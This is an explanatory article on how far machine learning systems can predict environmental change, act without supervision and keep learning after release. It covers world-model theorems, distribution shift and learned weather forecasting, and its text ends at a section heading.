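# Whether AI systems can predict environmental change, act unsupervised and improve from new data

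## Three capabilities and the terms used to describe them

Machine learning is the branch of computing in which programs acquire their behaviour from data rather than from rules written by a programmer. A system's environment is everything outside it that it observes or acts on, such as a street, a web page or the atmosphere. Whether a machine learning system can cope on its own with a changing environment depends on three capabilities. The first is predicting how the environment will change, including as a result of the system's own actions. The second is acting without supervision, which means working from raw sensory input, such as pixels, sound or joint angles, with no person describing the scene or standing by to correct the system. The third is learning after release, which means that performance keeps improving as new data arrive.

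### The loop of observation and action

All three capabilities can be described in terms of an agent and its environment. In their textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto define the agent as the part that selects actions and the environment as the part that responds to those actions and presents new situations. Control engineers use older terms, calling the agent a controller, the environment a plant and the action a control signal.

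Delivery robots offer a concrete example. They already carry meals along the pavements of Chicago, where CBS News covered a pilot programme in *Delivery robot goes viral after crashing into West Town bus shelter*. In a hypothetical town with a river, a robot's depot is on the west bank and its customers live on the east bank. There are two bridges, one near the depot and one further away. One Monday, the council closes the near bridge for repairs.

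At any moment the town is in some state: where the robot stands, how much charge its battery holds, who is on the pavement, whether each bridge is open. The robot does not receive this state. It receives an observation, which might consist of camera images, wheel-sensor readings and a satellite position. A policy, the rule by which a system turns what it has observed into an action, then selects an action such as "turn left". The town passes into a new state, partly because of that action and partly through events that have nothing to do with the robot, and the cycle begins again. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2026) sets out this order formally. With s for the state, o for the observation and a for the action at time t, one turn of the loop is:

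oₜ ~ O(sₜ)  →  aₜ ~ π(o₀, a₀, …, oₜ)  →  sₜ₊₁ ~ T(sₜ, aₜ)

The sign ~ means "drawn at random from". O is the rule that produces observations from states, π is the policy, and T is the transition function, which gives the probability of each next state. T is part of the town itself. A world model is a learned predictor of how the town will change, usually given the robot's action.

The policy uses the whole history because a single observation is rarely enough. A camera at the depot cannot show the near bridge, for example. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts a policy that depends only on the latest observation with one that depends on the full history of observations and actions, and can therefore estimate the parts of the state that are out of view. Suppose the robot meets the barrier, turns round and returns to the depot, where the street looks just as it did twenty minutes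 earlier. Only a policy that uses the earlier images can now send the robot a different way.

Sutton and Barto count as environment anything that the agent cannot change arbitrarily, which usually includes even the robot's own motors and sensors. A worn wheel is then a change in the environment, just as the closed bridge is. They also leave the level of description open. An action may be a voltage on a motor or a choice of where to go, and a state may consist of sensor readings or of symbols that stand for objects. The level of description matters for any claim that a system works from raw input, because a dispatcher who types "near bridge closed" into the robot's route planner has done part of the perceiving for it.

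Some invented figures show how the capabilities differ in their effects. Suppose a delivery takes 15 minutes over the near bridge and 25 over the far one, and the robot reaches the near bridge 10 minutes after setting out. On the first day of the closure, it drives to the barrier, returns to the depot and takes the far route, which takes 45 minutes in all. If the robot learns nothing from this, it repeats the wasted trip every day, and five days of one delivery each take 225 minutes. If it remembers after Monday that the bridge is closed, the total is 45 minutes plus four trips of 25, or 145. If it foresees the closure, perhaps because its camera picked up a notice the week before, it takes the far route every day and the total is 125.

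These totals don't show whether a person was steering, since a remote operator with a joystick could produce any of them, so supervision has to be measured separately. *Learning Sidewalk Autopilot from Multi-Scale Imitation with Corrective Behavior Expansion* (2026) describes trials on a 400-metre route in which a human operator took control whenever the robot left its path or collided with something, and the researchers counted these interventions. Even a count of zero would not show who chose the destination or who could stop the robot, which is why autonomy has several senses.

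### How developers make a model

In current systems, the policy and the world model, if there is one, are usually neural networks. A neural network consists of layers of simple processing units, and each connection between units has a strength, a number called a weight. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a training algorithm adjusts the weights in response to the model's mistakes so that its performance improves. The weights store whatever the network has learned from its training data.

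Training starts with pretraining, in which developers train the network on a large and varied dataset for weeks or months. The largest datasets contain billions or trillions of examples. For the delivery robot, the data might be street video from hundreds of cities. The resulting base model has broad abilities but is not specialized for any task.

Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of data that suits the intended use, such as recordings of people steering this type of robot. Developers may add reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs or actions and receives a numerical reward for desirable ones and a penalty for undesirable ones. The robot might earn a point for every parcel it delivers and lose a fraction of a point for every minute on the road. This training would probably start in a simulator, where collisions do no damage. Sutton and Barto advise designers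 to reward the result they want rather than a way of achieving it, since a chess program that earns points for capturing pieces may capture pieces and lose the game. Similarly, a robot that earned points for crossing the near bridge might cross it repeatedly without delivering the parcel.

A trained model is one part of a product. Developers connect it to its task with a scaffold, which consists of prompts, memory, tools and control code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. The robot's scaffold would include a street map, a log of past trips and an emergency stop. Deployment is the period when people use the finished system.

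### What stays fixed after release

A model's weights normally change during training and stay constant during deployment (*SoftModel*, 2026). The paper also points out that the network's structure stays fixed then, which gets less attention, and that this structure limits what any later adjustment of the weights could achieve.

Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) conclude in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* that deployed models "learn essentially nothing". When a model no longer suits its environment, they argue, human experts have to build a new one with new data, so the engineers do the learning on the machine's behalf. That is a fair description of the weights in most products, but it is too strong for whole systems. *Harness Continual Learning* (2026) keeps the model's weights fixed and treats the memory and capabilities around it (the "harness", roughly what others call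 the scaffold) as the part that takes in new behaviour. If the robot's log contains the line "near bridge closed", a policy that takes the log as input can route the robot over the far bridge without any change in its weights. Researchers use the term in-context learning for performance gains that come from information in a model's current input. These gains last only while the information is available, so if someone wipes the log, the robot drives to the barrier again.

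Developers leave a model's weights unchanged for both technical and administrative reasons. *SoftModel* gives the technical reason that unrestricted updating can destroy earlier abilities, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) puts more stress on the administrative reason. Between its release and its retirement, a model accumulates benchmark reports, integration tests, safety reviews and sometimes an outside body's approval, all of which refer to one specific set of weights and no longer describe the model once those weights change.

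According to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026), providers therefore tend to update language models centrally and in batches, every few weeks or months, rather than after each conversation. They can also connect a model to a database of recent facts, which needs no retraining. Either way, what one robot met at the barrier on Monday changes the weights only if the provider collects the record and trains on it.

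### Distribution shift and non-stationary environments

Frozen weights would do no harm if conditions in use always resembled those in the training data. A difference between the two is called distribution shift. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of test datasets, includes cases such as a tumour detector moved from one hospital to another and a wildlife classifier given pictures from unfamiliar camera traps. *Wild-Time* (2022) focuses on shifts that arise over time. A robot whose training video all came from dry summers undergoes a distribution shift when its owner puts it to work in a snowy town, even if the town's winters have been the same for centuries.

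A non-stationary environment is one whose rules of change vary over time. *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments* (2025) represents this as a sequence of transition rules, with P₀ applying up to time T₀, P₁ from then until T₁, and so on. For example, until Monday, "drive forward" at the near bridge takes the robot to the east bank almost every time, but from Monday the same action takes it to a barrier. Rewards can also change over time, as *Quantifying the Impact of Non-Stationarity in Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control* (2020) notes. If customers began paying for punctuality instead of speed, the best route might change even though the streets stayed the same.

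An environment can be random and still be stationary. *Robust Route Planning for Sidewalk Delivery Robots* (2025) simulates robots whose travel times vary with pedestrian flows and randomly placed obstacles. If a crowd at noon is as likely this month as it was last month, the environment is stationary in that respect, even though crowds appear on some days and not others.

The closed bridge is harder to classify because that depends on what the designer includes in the state. Suppose the state records whether the near bridge is open or closed, and the transition function gives a small daily chance of a switch from one to the other. Then Monday's closure changed the state but not the rules, since closed bridges always stopped robots. If the state doesn't record this, the same closure is a change in the rules. The traffic-signal paper accordingly lists partial observation of the state among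 the main causes of non-stationarity. A designer who anticipated closures can give the robot a policy that handles them with fixed weights and a memory, but a closure that nobody anticipated requires new learning.

Not every change is a distribution shift. If the training data already included many towns where bridges closed and reopened, Monday's events resemble that data, and a frozen policy may still work.

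The cause of a change also matters. Khetarpal and colleagues, in *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020), separate passive drivers, which operate whatever the agent does, from active ones, which depend on its behaviour, and they allow for mixtures. Roadworks are a passive driver, but the driver is active if the council bans robots from the far bridge because too many of them crowd it. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) also distinguishes changes by pace. When the change is a slow trend, a learner does best to keep whatever structure persists from year to year and ignore the noise. When a single fact changes, it has to replace that item and leave the rest untouched, as when the robot must drop the near bridge from its routes without getting worse at handling kerbs.

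The reopening is harder for the robot to detect than the closure, which it discovers by running into the barrier. If the robot has switched to the far bridge, it receives no sign when the council removes the barrier. It keeps taking 25 minutes for a 15-minute trip until someone tells it or its policy makes it check the original bridge.

### Systems with one capability and not the others

Prediction, action and learning can exist separately in familiar machines. A weather model uses measurements of the present atmosphere to compute its condition some days ahead. It takes no actions, and although people may change their plans because of a forecast, the forecast does not affect the weather. In terms of the loop, the model predicts the next state without including an action.

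A plain thermostat runs a complete feedback loop. It compares a temperature reading with a set point, switches the boiler on or off, and receives a new reading from the warmer or cooler room, for months, with no person involved. It does not predict, so if someone leaves a window open in January, the boiler simply runs. It does not learn either. Dupoux and colleagues place fixed controllers of this general type under control theory, where engineers derive the policy mathematically at design time and no training follows. In a neighbouring category, adaptive control, the controller re-estimates certain parameters during operation. A thermostat that kept re-estimating how fast the house loses heat would both act and learn, on a very small scale.

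A spam filter that retrains every night on the messages users marked as junk that day changes its weights during deployment. It needs to, because spammers reword their messages to get past it (an active driver, in Khetarpal and colleagues' terms). Yet it pursues no goal comparable to delivering a parcel. Moving a message into the junk folder is an action in a limited sense, but the training scores each label separately and doesn't select any label for its effect on tomorrow's mail.

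A plain yes or no to the whole question is therefore misleading. A "yes" could be based on the weather model, the thermostat and the spam filter together, though none of them does what the other two do. A "no" could be based only on a system's frozen weights, even if the system forecasts very well. Each capability also varies with the environment. For example, a robot might predict a pedestrian's next step very well but not predict the council's roadworks at all.

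Self-improvement is a lasting gain that a system's own activity brings about, so whether it has occurred also depends on what counts as the system. Suppose a company downloads footage from its fleet of robots every evening, its engineers retrain the policy, and the robots receive new weights on Friday. The new data makes the robots better on Saturday than they were on Thursday. The company and its robots, counted as one system, have improved from their own experience, but a robot counted alone has not improved itself, because other people improved it.

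## What it means to predict change, and whether acting well requires it

Over the week of the closure, the delivery robot that foresees it spends 100 minutes less on the road than the robot that learns nothing. People use "prediction" both for foreseeing a closure and for foreseeing where a pedestrian will be in two seconds, though the tasks are very different. Researchers were already arguing in 1970 about whether a system needs to predict anything to act well.

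### Three kinds of change

Some changes follow fixed rules and don't depend on the robot. Predictions of these changes take the form P(s'|s), the probability of the next state s' given the present state s. For example, the traffic light outside the depot turns green forty seconds after it turns red, and a pedestrian walking steadily towards the kerb will probably reach it.

Other changes are effects of the robot's own action, a, and predictions of them take the form P(s'|s,a). For example, the pedestrian may step aside if the robot rolls forward, but she walks on if it waits.

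Suppose a camera at the junction by the depot records 100 robots, and 70 of them turn left towards the near bridge. A model trained on this video, without the steering commands, gives the next robot a 70% chance of being on the near-bridge road a minute later. That number doesn't help a robot choose a route, because the robot will almost always end up on that road if it turns left and almost never if it turns right. More generally, Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that predictors which leave out the action average over whatever behaviour the data contain. The 70% also becomes wrong as soon as the company reprograms its robots to prefer the far bridge, even though nothing in the town has changed.

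The closure changes the rules if the state doesn't record which bridges are open. Zhu writes the transition rule as p(s'|s,a,e), where e is the particular environment, such as one kitchen or office among many. The agent isn't told e and has to infer it from its past observations and actions. Zhu assumes that e stays fixed within an episode but may differ between episodes. If each delivery is an episode, this covers a bridge that closes overnight but not one that closes while the robot is on its way.

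Detecting that the rules have changed is easier than predicting that they will. A robot that meets a barrier across a bridge has good evidence of a change. To predict the closure, it would need to know a pattern in such changes, for instance that the council repairs bridges in spring or posts a notice a week ahead. A change in the rules is predictable only to the extent that it follows a pattern.

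### Anticipation and the meanings of "world model"

In *Anticipatory Systems* (1985), the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen defined an anticipatory system as one that contains a predictive model of itself, its environment or both, and changes its present state according to what the model predicts for a later time. A weather model does not meet this definition because it takes no action, nor does a plain thermostat, which has no model.

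The robot that takes the far bridge on Monday is harder to classify. It may have read the notice, predicted a barrier and chosen its route for that reason, which would make it anticipatory. Or its training may have left it with a habit of avoiding any bridge with an orange notice, without any prediction of Monday's traffic. A passer-by could not tell which from the route alone. Rosen's definition concerns what happens inside a system, so good behaviour does not show that a system meets it without a further argument that the behaviour implies an internal model.

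Any such argument depends on what "model" means, and usage varies widely. Zhu adopts a broad definition, under which a world model is a learned representation that captures aspects of an environment's structure, state or dynamics and supports understanding, prediction or decisions. The main varieties differ in what they predict and from what information:

| Variety | What it predicts | From what | For the delivery robot |
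|---|---|---|---|
| Action-conditioned model | The next observation | The history and a chosen action | The camera image after a left turn |
| Action-unconditioned model | The next observation | The history, without the current action | The next frame of a street video |
| Latent-space model | The next compressed summary of the situation | The current summary, often with an action | Whether the kerb ahead will be clear, without drawing the scene |
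| World-action model | The next observation and the action together | The history and the task | The coming image and the steering command |
| Language model | The next piece of text | The preceding text | A description of what happens at a closed bridge |

Video predictors usually don't take actions as input. Dreamer, a reinforcement learning system, predicts latent states, which are summaries of what it observes. Accurate predictions are useful only if what they predict matters to the decision, and latent models have a particular weakness here. In Zhu's extreme case, the summary is the same whatever the robot sees, so the model predicts the next summary perfectly but is useless for choosing an action.

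The table includes language models because their training text describes many actions and their consequences. Zhu calls them implicit world models, but warns that a model can produce a plausible sequence and still make inaccurate predictions about unfamiliar actions or over long periods.

Other researchers use the term for an internal representation of the present situation, such as the position of the pieces in a board game, rather than a forecast of what happens next. The theorems on whether agents need world models use a narrower meaning than any of these: an estimate of P(s'|s,a), the probability of reaching state s' after taking action a in state s, with a known limit on the estimate's error.

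### Brooks's argument

The roboticist Rodney Brooks gave the best-known argument against the need for models in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991). As summarized in *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can arise from loops of perception and action without any explicit representation of the world.

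The delivery robot shows the appeal of this. It doesn't need to remember where every kerb is if its camera can see them, and a stored map may be out of date. The world is a less practical model of what is out of view, because the robot has to travel to check it. The robot would find out that the near bridge has reopened by going to look, but during the closure each inspection takes 20 minutes, 10 to the barrier and 10 back.

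Richens and colleagues concede that later work has largely supported Brooks, because model-free agents, which learn to act without an explicit predictor, can handle a wide range of tasks. They also cite growing evidence that such agents learn implicit models during training. Agents may therefore need to learn a model even if developers don't have to build one in.

Conant and Ashby (1970) had earlier tried to prove that control requires a model. According to their good regulator theorem, every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues argue that the theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, the regulator follows a deterministic policy, one that always gives the same action in the same circumstances. That policy may be constant. A boiler that never switches off follows such a policy, but it isn't a model of the house in any useful sense.

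### What Richens and colleagues prove

Their own theorem concerns an agent that accepts goals. Given the same history and goal, its policy always returns the same action. A simple goal is to reach a certain state now, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals can be chained, as in "collect the parcel, then cross the river, then hand it over", and alternatives can be joined by "or". The goal depth n is the number of sub-goals in the longest chain, so the parcel goal has a depth of 3.

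The failure rate δ sets how far the agent may fall short of the best possible policy. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the highest chance any policy could achieve. If the best possible policy would succeed 60% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must succeed at least 54% of the time.

The environment must also have finitely many states and at least two actions, and the agent must observe the state in full. The environment must be stationary, meaning that its transition probabilities never change, and communicating, meaning that some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other.

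Under these conditions, Richens and colleagues show that an outsider who knows only the policy can work out the transition probabilities. The outsider asks the agent to choose between two incompatible goals and notes which one it pursues. Suppose the robot has a 0.8 probability of crossing the near bridge when it drives forward, because crowds sometimes force it back. The outsider gives it this composite goal: either flash the left lamp and then cross on at most k of the next 25 attempts, or flash the right lamp and then cross on more than k. The robot's first action commits it to one alternative, and a competent robot picks the one it is more likely to achieve.

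The outsider then raises k step by step. At k = 19, the chance of at most 19 crossings is about 38% and the chance of more is about 62%, so the robot flashes the right lamp. At k = 20, the figures are about 58% and 42%, so it flashes the left. The switch at 20 out of 25 gives an estimate of 0.8. A robot with δ = 0.1 must also switch at k = 20 in this example, because it needs 90% of the best available chance, and the wrong lamp would give it only 62% of that chance at k = 19 and 73% at k = 20. The outsider needs only the robot's first action for each value of k and doesn't have to watch it attempt any crossings.

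With P for the true probability and P̂ for the estimate, the theorem guarantees that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The 25 attempts give a depth of 51, because each attempt has two sub-goals (reach the bridge and drive forward, then end up on the required side) and the lamp adds one. With n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the denominator is 50 × 0.9 = 45. For an event with P = 0.5, the error is at most about 0.105, so the estimate lies between roughly 0.4 and 0.6.

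For P = 0.01, the limit on the error is about 0.021. This is about twice the probability, so an estimate of zero is within the guarantee. The method returns zero here because, if the robot skids on 1 approach in 100, the chance of no skid in 25 approaches is about 78%, and the robot chooses "at most none" straight away. A robot that treats skids as impossible would make the same choices. Even a perfect robot would start to choose differently only at 69 attempts, or depth 139, where at least one skid becomes more likely than none. Reducing the guaranteed error to 0.005 with the same failure rate would require a depth of 881.

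Longer chains of sub-goals can also make up for a poor success rate. For an agent with δ = 0.9, which may achieve as little as a tenth of the best possible success rate, the guarantee at depth 451 is the same as for the better agent at depth 51. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent that handles long chains of sub-goals must have learned an accurate model, even if it fails often, and that no training method avoids this.

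### Agents that look one step ahead

The formula divides by zero at n = 1, so it gives no guarantee there. A second theorem by Richens and colleagues shows that this limit is a fact about myopic agents, whose goals must all come true immediately after the first action, and not a defect of the proof. Nobody can recover any information about the probability of a given transition from such an agent, even a perfect one.

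A myopic agent only needs to know which action is best for each target. A robot trying to reach the bridge at the next step must know that driving forward is more likely to get it there than reversing. It doesn't need to know whether driving forward works 90% or 30% of the time. The proof uses environments in which every action has the same effect. Any choice is then optimal, so the agent's choices are compatible with any probability of reaching the target.

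This is compatible with much of Brooks's position. A thermostat is effectively a myopic agent, and so is a robot that stops when something appears in front of it. The first theorem also doesn't cover a robot that only ever pursues one fixed goal, even if the goal takes an hour, because the proof requires an agent that responds competently to many goals. The theorem rules out an agent that is competent at many multi-step goals but has learned nothing from which its environment could be reconstructed.

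### How far the premises hold

Real agents don't meet the competence condition because it allows no exceptions. An agent that fails completely at one goal has δ = 1, however well it does at the others, and the guarantee no longer applies. Richens and colleagues therefore tested agents that broke the condition. They generated random environments with 20 states and 5 actions, trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience, and extracted a model from each policy with a simplified version of the method. Although every agent failed completely at some goals, the extracted models' average error with goals up to depth 50 fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced.

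This is good evidence that the extraction tolerates imperfect agents, but weak evidence against Brooks. The agents in the experiment were model-based, meaning each one learned a transition model and planned with it, so the researchers recovered a model they had designed the agents to have. Testing agents trained without one would have been more informative.

The theorem requires that every state be reachable from every other, which rules out irreversible events. It does not apply to a town where the robot can fall into the river, for example, because no sequence of actions would bring the robot back.

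The extraction assumes stationarity, the condition that matters most for predicting change, which means that the crossing probability is the same on the first attempt as on the twenty-fifth. If the council closes the bridge after ten attempts, there is no single probability to recover. The theorem therefore covers the effects of the robot's actions under fixed rules, but not changes in the rules.

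Recording the bridge's condition in the state would restore stationarity, but the closure would then be a rare event, and the theorem's error bound is loose for rare events. If the bridge closes on 1 day in 1,000, the bound at n = 51 and δ = 0.1 is about 0.0067, nearly seven times the probability of a closure. Either way, an agent can satisfy the theorem without having learned that bridges close.

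Full observation is just as unrealistic, since the robot can't see the near bridge from the depot. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops both this premise and the premise that the agent never acts at random. Allowing random choice means the failure rate must now be below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin between two alternatives always achieves at least half of the best possible success, and its choice reveals nothing.

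Cifuentes explains that the extension to partial observation is weaker than the title suggests. Goals in the proof refer to the true state of the world, whether or not the agent can see it, and they have no deadline. A robot with tape over its camera could therefore drive around at random and would eventually make its 25 attempts at the bridge. Its only real decision is which lamp to flash at the start. For that it needs the true crossing probability, and the theorem doesn't show how a blind robot could have learned it. If the goals referred to observations instead, such as "see the sign on the east bank", the blind robot would do as well as any other while knowing nothing about the town. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for taking too long might make the result false.

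*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) gives a more useful result about memory. It argues that, under partial observation, an agent that performs well must have a memory that distinguishes any two histories implying clearly different odds for an outcome on which it is tested. Good performance alone does not allow anyone to recover the transition probabilities, because different hidden workings can produce identical behaviour. To perform well, the robot back at the depot must remember meeting the barrier, because nothing in view there shows that the chance of crossing the near bridge has fallen to zero.

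Nayebi also replaces the strict competence condition with an average over goals, which suits real agents better but gives a weaker guarantee. In his bound for fully observed environments, an average failure rate of 0.1 adds more than 0.1 to the possible error however long the goals are, whereas in Richens and colleagues' bound, long enough goals make the possible error arbitrarily small.

Nayebi claims that an agent whose tasks come from a mixture of regimes must keep track of which regime it is in. Of these results, this is the closest to a theorem about changing rules. A robot that performs well whether the bridge is open or closed, for example, would need some internal variable to distinguish the two cases. But an agent can know which rules hold today without foreseeing that they will change tomorrow. The claim also does not cover regimes on which nobody has tested the agent. Nayebi notes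 that no theorem of this type can show that an agent must make distinctions that its goals never test.

### Coping with shifts requires knowledge of causes

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove a different theorem, which concerns distribution shift. If an agent makes good decisions after many different changes to its environment, it must have learned a causal model, which records which variables influence which. Such a model can predict what happens when something outside the system forces a variable to take a new value, as well as which variables tend to go together.

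Suppose open umbrellas and slippery pavements nearly always occur together in the robot's training video. A robot that slows down whenever it sees umbrellas will do well in that town. But it will slow down needlessly if a shop hands out free parasols in dry weather, and drive too fast if the council hoses the street on a sunny day. To choose the right speed in both cases, it must have learned that umbrellas don't make pavements wet, which it can't learn just from how often the two occur together, however much data it has.

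Richens and Everitt model each shift as an intervention of this type. They prove that, for almost all decision tasks in their class, the agent's best policies under a large enough set of shifts determine the whole causal structure that bears on its success. Nearly optimal policies determine an approximation of that structure, and when they fall only slightly short of optimal, the error grows in proportion to the shortfall. Conversely, an agent with an approximately correct causal model can find nearly optimal policies after a shift.

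Predicting change takes more than competence at many goals. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can plan perfectly from the transition probabilities without knowing which of two simultaneous variables causes the other. Such an agent could pursue any goal in an unchanged town and still make mistakes when the parasols appear.

The theorem assumes the idealized case in which the agent knows what shift has occurred, so the robot learns about the free parasols before it sets its speed. It excludes shifts that introduce new variables, such as the town's first electric scooters. It also applies only to unmediated tasks, in which the decision does not affect the part of the environment that determines success. Judging whether a pavement is slippery is unmediated, but choosing a route is not, because the route determines where the robot is next. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*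 (2026) cites a more recent paper that, according to its title, reaches the same conclusion "even under mediation", which would remove the restriction to unmediated tasks.

### Encoded information and models in use

The most serious objection to the 2025 theorem is that information encoded in a policy need not be a model that the agent uses. A taxi driver may have memorized the best turn for thousands of journeys without ever thinking about the speed of any street. With enough of those answers, a stranger could calculate which streets are slow. Similarly, the outsider with the lamps does the calculation, and the robot only supplies the choices. Richens and colleagues accept this point, writing that their proof establishes a model encoded in the policy, "not its specific use", and that it supports no deeper claim about what the agent knows.

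The objection succeeds against one reading of the theorem. The theorem doesn't show that a competent agent plans, or that it is anticipatory in Rosen's sense, which requires the model's predictions to bring about the present behaviour. Evidence that they do has to come from inside the system. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study the internal workings of neural networks, look for a representation of the environment in a network's activity, alter it, and check whether the network's actions change as if the world had changed. The lamp method works without access to the network's internals, so it can't show which part of the network produced the actions.

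Some evidence also suggests that learning to predict can help a system even if it doesn't predict while it acts. Zhu describes Fast-WAM, a model trained both to predict future video frames and to produce actions. In use, it produces actions without predicting frames, yet performs competitively with systems that do both. Zhu suggests that the benefit may come from the representations the network learns during training.

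The objection is weaker against the claim that an agent's competence depends on what it has learned about its environment. An agent can't reliably achieve long chains of varied goals unless the relevant probabilities have shaped its policy, whether they are stored in a separate predictor or spread across many memorized responses. Where nobody can learn those probabilities in advance, Richens and colleagues expect that an agent will have to learn partly while acting, at the pace of the environment's responses.

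## Forecasting weather and world events

Weather models make predictions but don't act on them, and measurements show within days how accurate those predictions were. This makes weather forecasting a good way to test whether a learned predictor can handle conditions unlike those in its training data. Language models now forecast politics, economics and conflict, but those forecasts are much harder to test fairly.

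### How a learned weather model works

A physics-based model starts from a map of the present atmosphere and computes the next map by solving the equations of fluid motion and heat. A learned model replaces the equations with a neural network trained on past weather. The training data usually come from ERA5, a reanalysis produced by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). A reanalysis reconstructs past weather by combining old measurements with a single forecasting model, which fills in places and hours without measurements.

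FourCastNet, an early learned model, is a simple example. As Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, describe it, the network receives 20 atmospheric variables on a global grid and predicts the same variables six hours later:

x(t + 6 h) = M(x(t), θ)

Here x is the state of the atmosphere, M is the network and θ is the set of its weights. Training adjusts θ until the outputs are close to the ERA5 data for six hours later. To forecast further ahead, the model takes its own output as its next input. A ten-day forecast takes 40 such steps, and an error in an early step carries into every later one.

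Most learned models still depend on a physics-based model when they run, because they need a complete map to start from, called an analysis. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) explains that the centre makes its analysis by combining readings from satellites, weather stations and aircraft with a short forecast from its existing system. ECMWF is now testing a learned model that instead works from raw sensor readings and predicts later observations without any analysis.

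Learned models need very little computing to run. According to Carrier Management (2026), the American weather agency NOAA has one that completes a 16-day forecast in about 40 minutes, using 0.3% of the computing its physics-based counterpart needs. This makes it easier to run an ensemble, a set of forecasts that differ slightly in their starting point or in random choices along the way. If 10 of 50 forecasts put tomorrow's temperature above 40°C, the ensemble gives that event a probability of 20%. A deterministic model gives only a single forecast.

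### What weather services use

ECMWF has run its machine-learning model, AIFS, operationally since 25 February 2025 and an ensemble version since 1 July 2025. Haiden and Chevallier, in *Forecast performance 2025*, report that AIFS's errors several days ahead are typically 5–15% smaller than those of IFS, the centre's physics-based model. Its rain forecasts are about 10% better, equivalent to between half a day and a day of extra notice. AIFS also places tropical cyclones more accurately, but its errors in their strength are generally larger because it forecasts them as too weak.

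ECMWF (2026) put a second version of AIFS into service on 12 May 2026, adding forecasts of waves and snow cover. On the same day it upgraded IFS, which produces the analysis from which AIFS starts. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that when the developers had earlier fed the first version of AIFS an analysis from the new IFS, its errors in temperature near the ground rose by up to 20%. This was a distribution shift, because the new analyses differed statistically from those in the training data even though the atmosphere had not changed. The developers had to fine-tune the model on several months of trial data from the new system, and small losses remained in the Arctic.

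In the United States, NOAA's *NCEP AIGEFS/HGEFS Operational Verification* reports that the agency's learned ensemble gives useful forecasts about one day further ahead than its physics-based ensemble. A hybrid that pools the members of both beats either alone, so the physics-based members must still contribute something that the learned ones lack. The National Hurricane Center has used Google DeepMind's model since 2025. The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that the model's three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, and that it showed a week ahead that Hurricane Isaias could form. Human specialists still decide which models to believe. Dan Brown, the centre's operations chief, says in the article that individual models can change a storm's track wildly from one run to the next.

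### Cyclones stronger than any in the training data

Average scores mostly reflect ordinary weather. Sun and colleagues instead tested whether a model can forecast the strongest tropical cyclones when its training data include only weaker ones. They trained FourCastNet from scratch on five versions of ERA5 for 1979–2015, with five networks for each version.

| Training data | What the researchers removed | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
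|---|---|---|
| Full | Nothing | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| Random | A quarter of the samples, none with a Category 3–5 storm | Similar to full |
| No strong cyclones | Every sample with a Category 3–5 storm, also a quarter | Far too weak |
| No strong Western Pacific cyclones | Samples with such storms in that basin | Storms there intensify, often to Category 5 |
| No strong North Atlantic cyclones | Samples with such storms in that basin | Storms there intensify, often to Category 5 |

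They measured a storm's strength by the lowest air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms. In ERA5, a Category 5 storm has a pressure below 970 hectopascals (hPa). The third data set contained no pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics. The test used 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, each with 51 slightly different starting states.

Without strong cyclones in its training data, the model predicted that a young storm would strengthen for about a day, until its pressure approached 988 hPa. After that, the strengthening slowed sharply, and the pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. When the forecast began from a storm that was already past this limit, the model predicted that it would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, every member of the ensemble predicted weakening while the real storm was strengthening towards Category 5. People relying on that forecast would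 have prepared for a moderate storm, with no warning that the real one was outside the range of the model's training data.

A shortage of data does not explain the problem, because the version that lost just as many samples at random did well. The model trained without strong cyclones matched the model trained on all the data on global weather, weaker storms and even the tracks of strong cyclones, so the usual scores would not have exposed the problem.

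The model's training data also included pressures below 988 hPa, because storms outside the tropics often reach them and those storms were not removed. But a tropical cyclone draws its energy from heat released by rising moist air, while a storm at higher latitudes draws it from contrasts in temperature, and wind and pressure are related differently in the two. The training data therefore lacked the pattern of wind and pressure that occurs when a tropical cyclone reaches such low pressures.

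The basin experiments are more encouraging. A model trained without any strong Western Pacific typhoons could still forecast one, apparently by drawing on strong cyclones elsewhere, and for 3 of the 13 typhoons tested it did about as well as the full model. The Atlantic result is weaker evidence because that version lost very few of its examples. Atlantic storms made up only about 9% of the samples removed from the third data set, compared with 51% for the Western Pacific.

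Sun and colleagues conclude that the model failed mainly for lack of examples rather than lack of physics. Near the centre of a real cyclone, wind and pressure balance in a known way. FourCastNet's forecasts violate this balance within about 200 km of the centre, but the full version violates it too and still predicts the strengthening. The researchers expect the same of other learned models, but they retrained only this one, partly because training it takes little compute.

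### Records and the margin by which they fall

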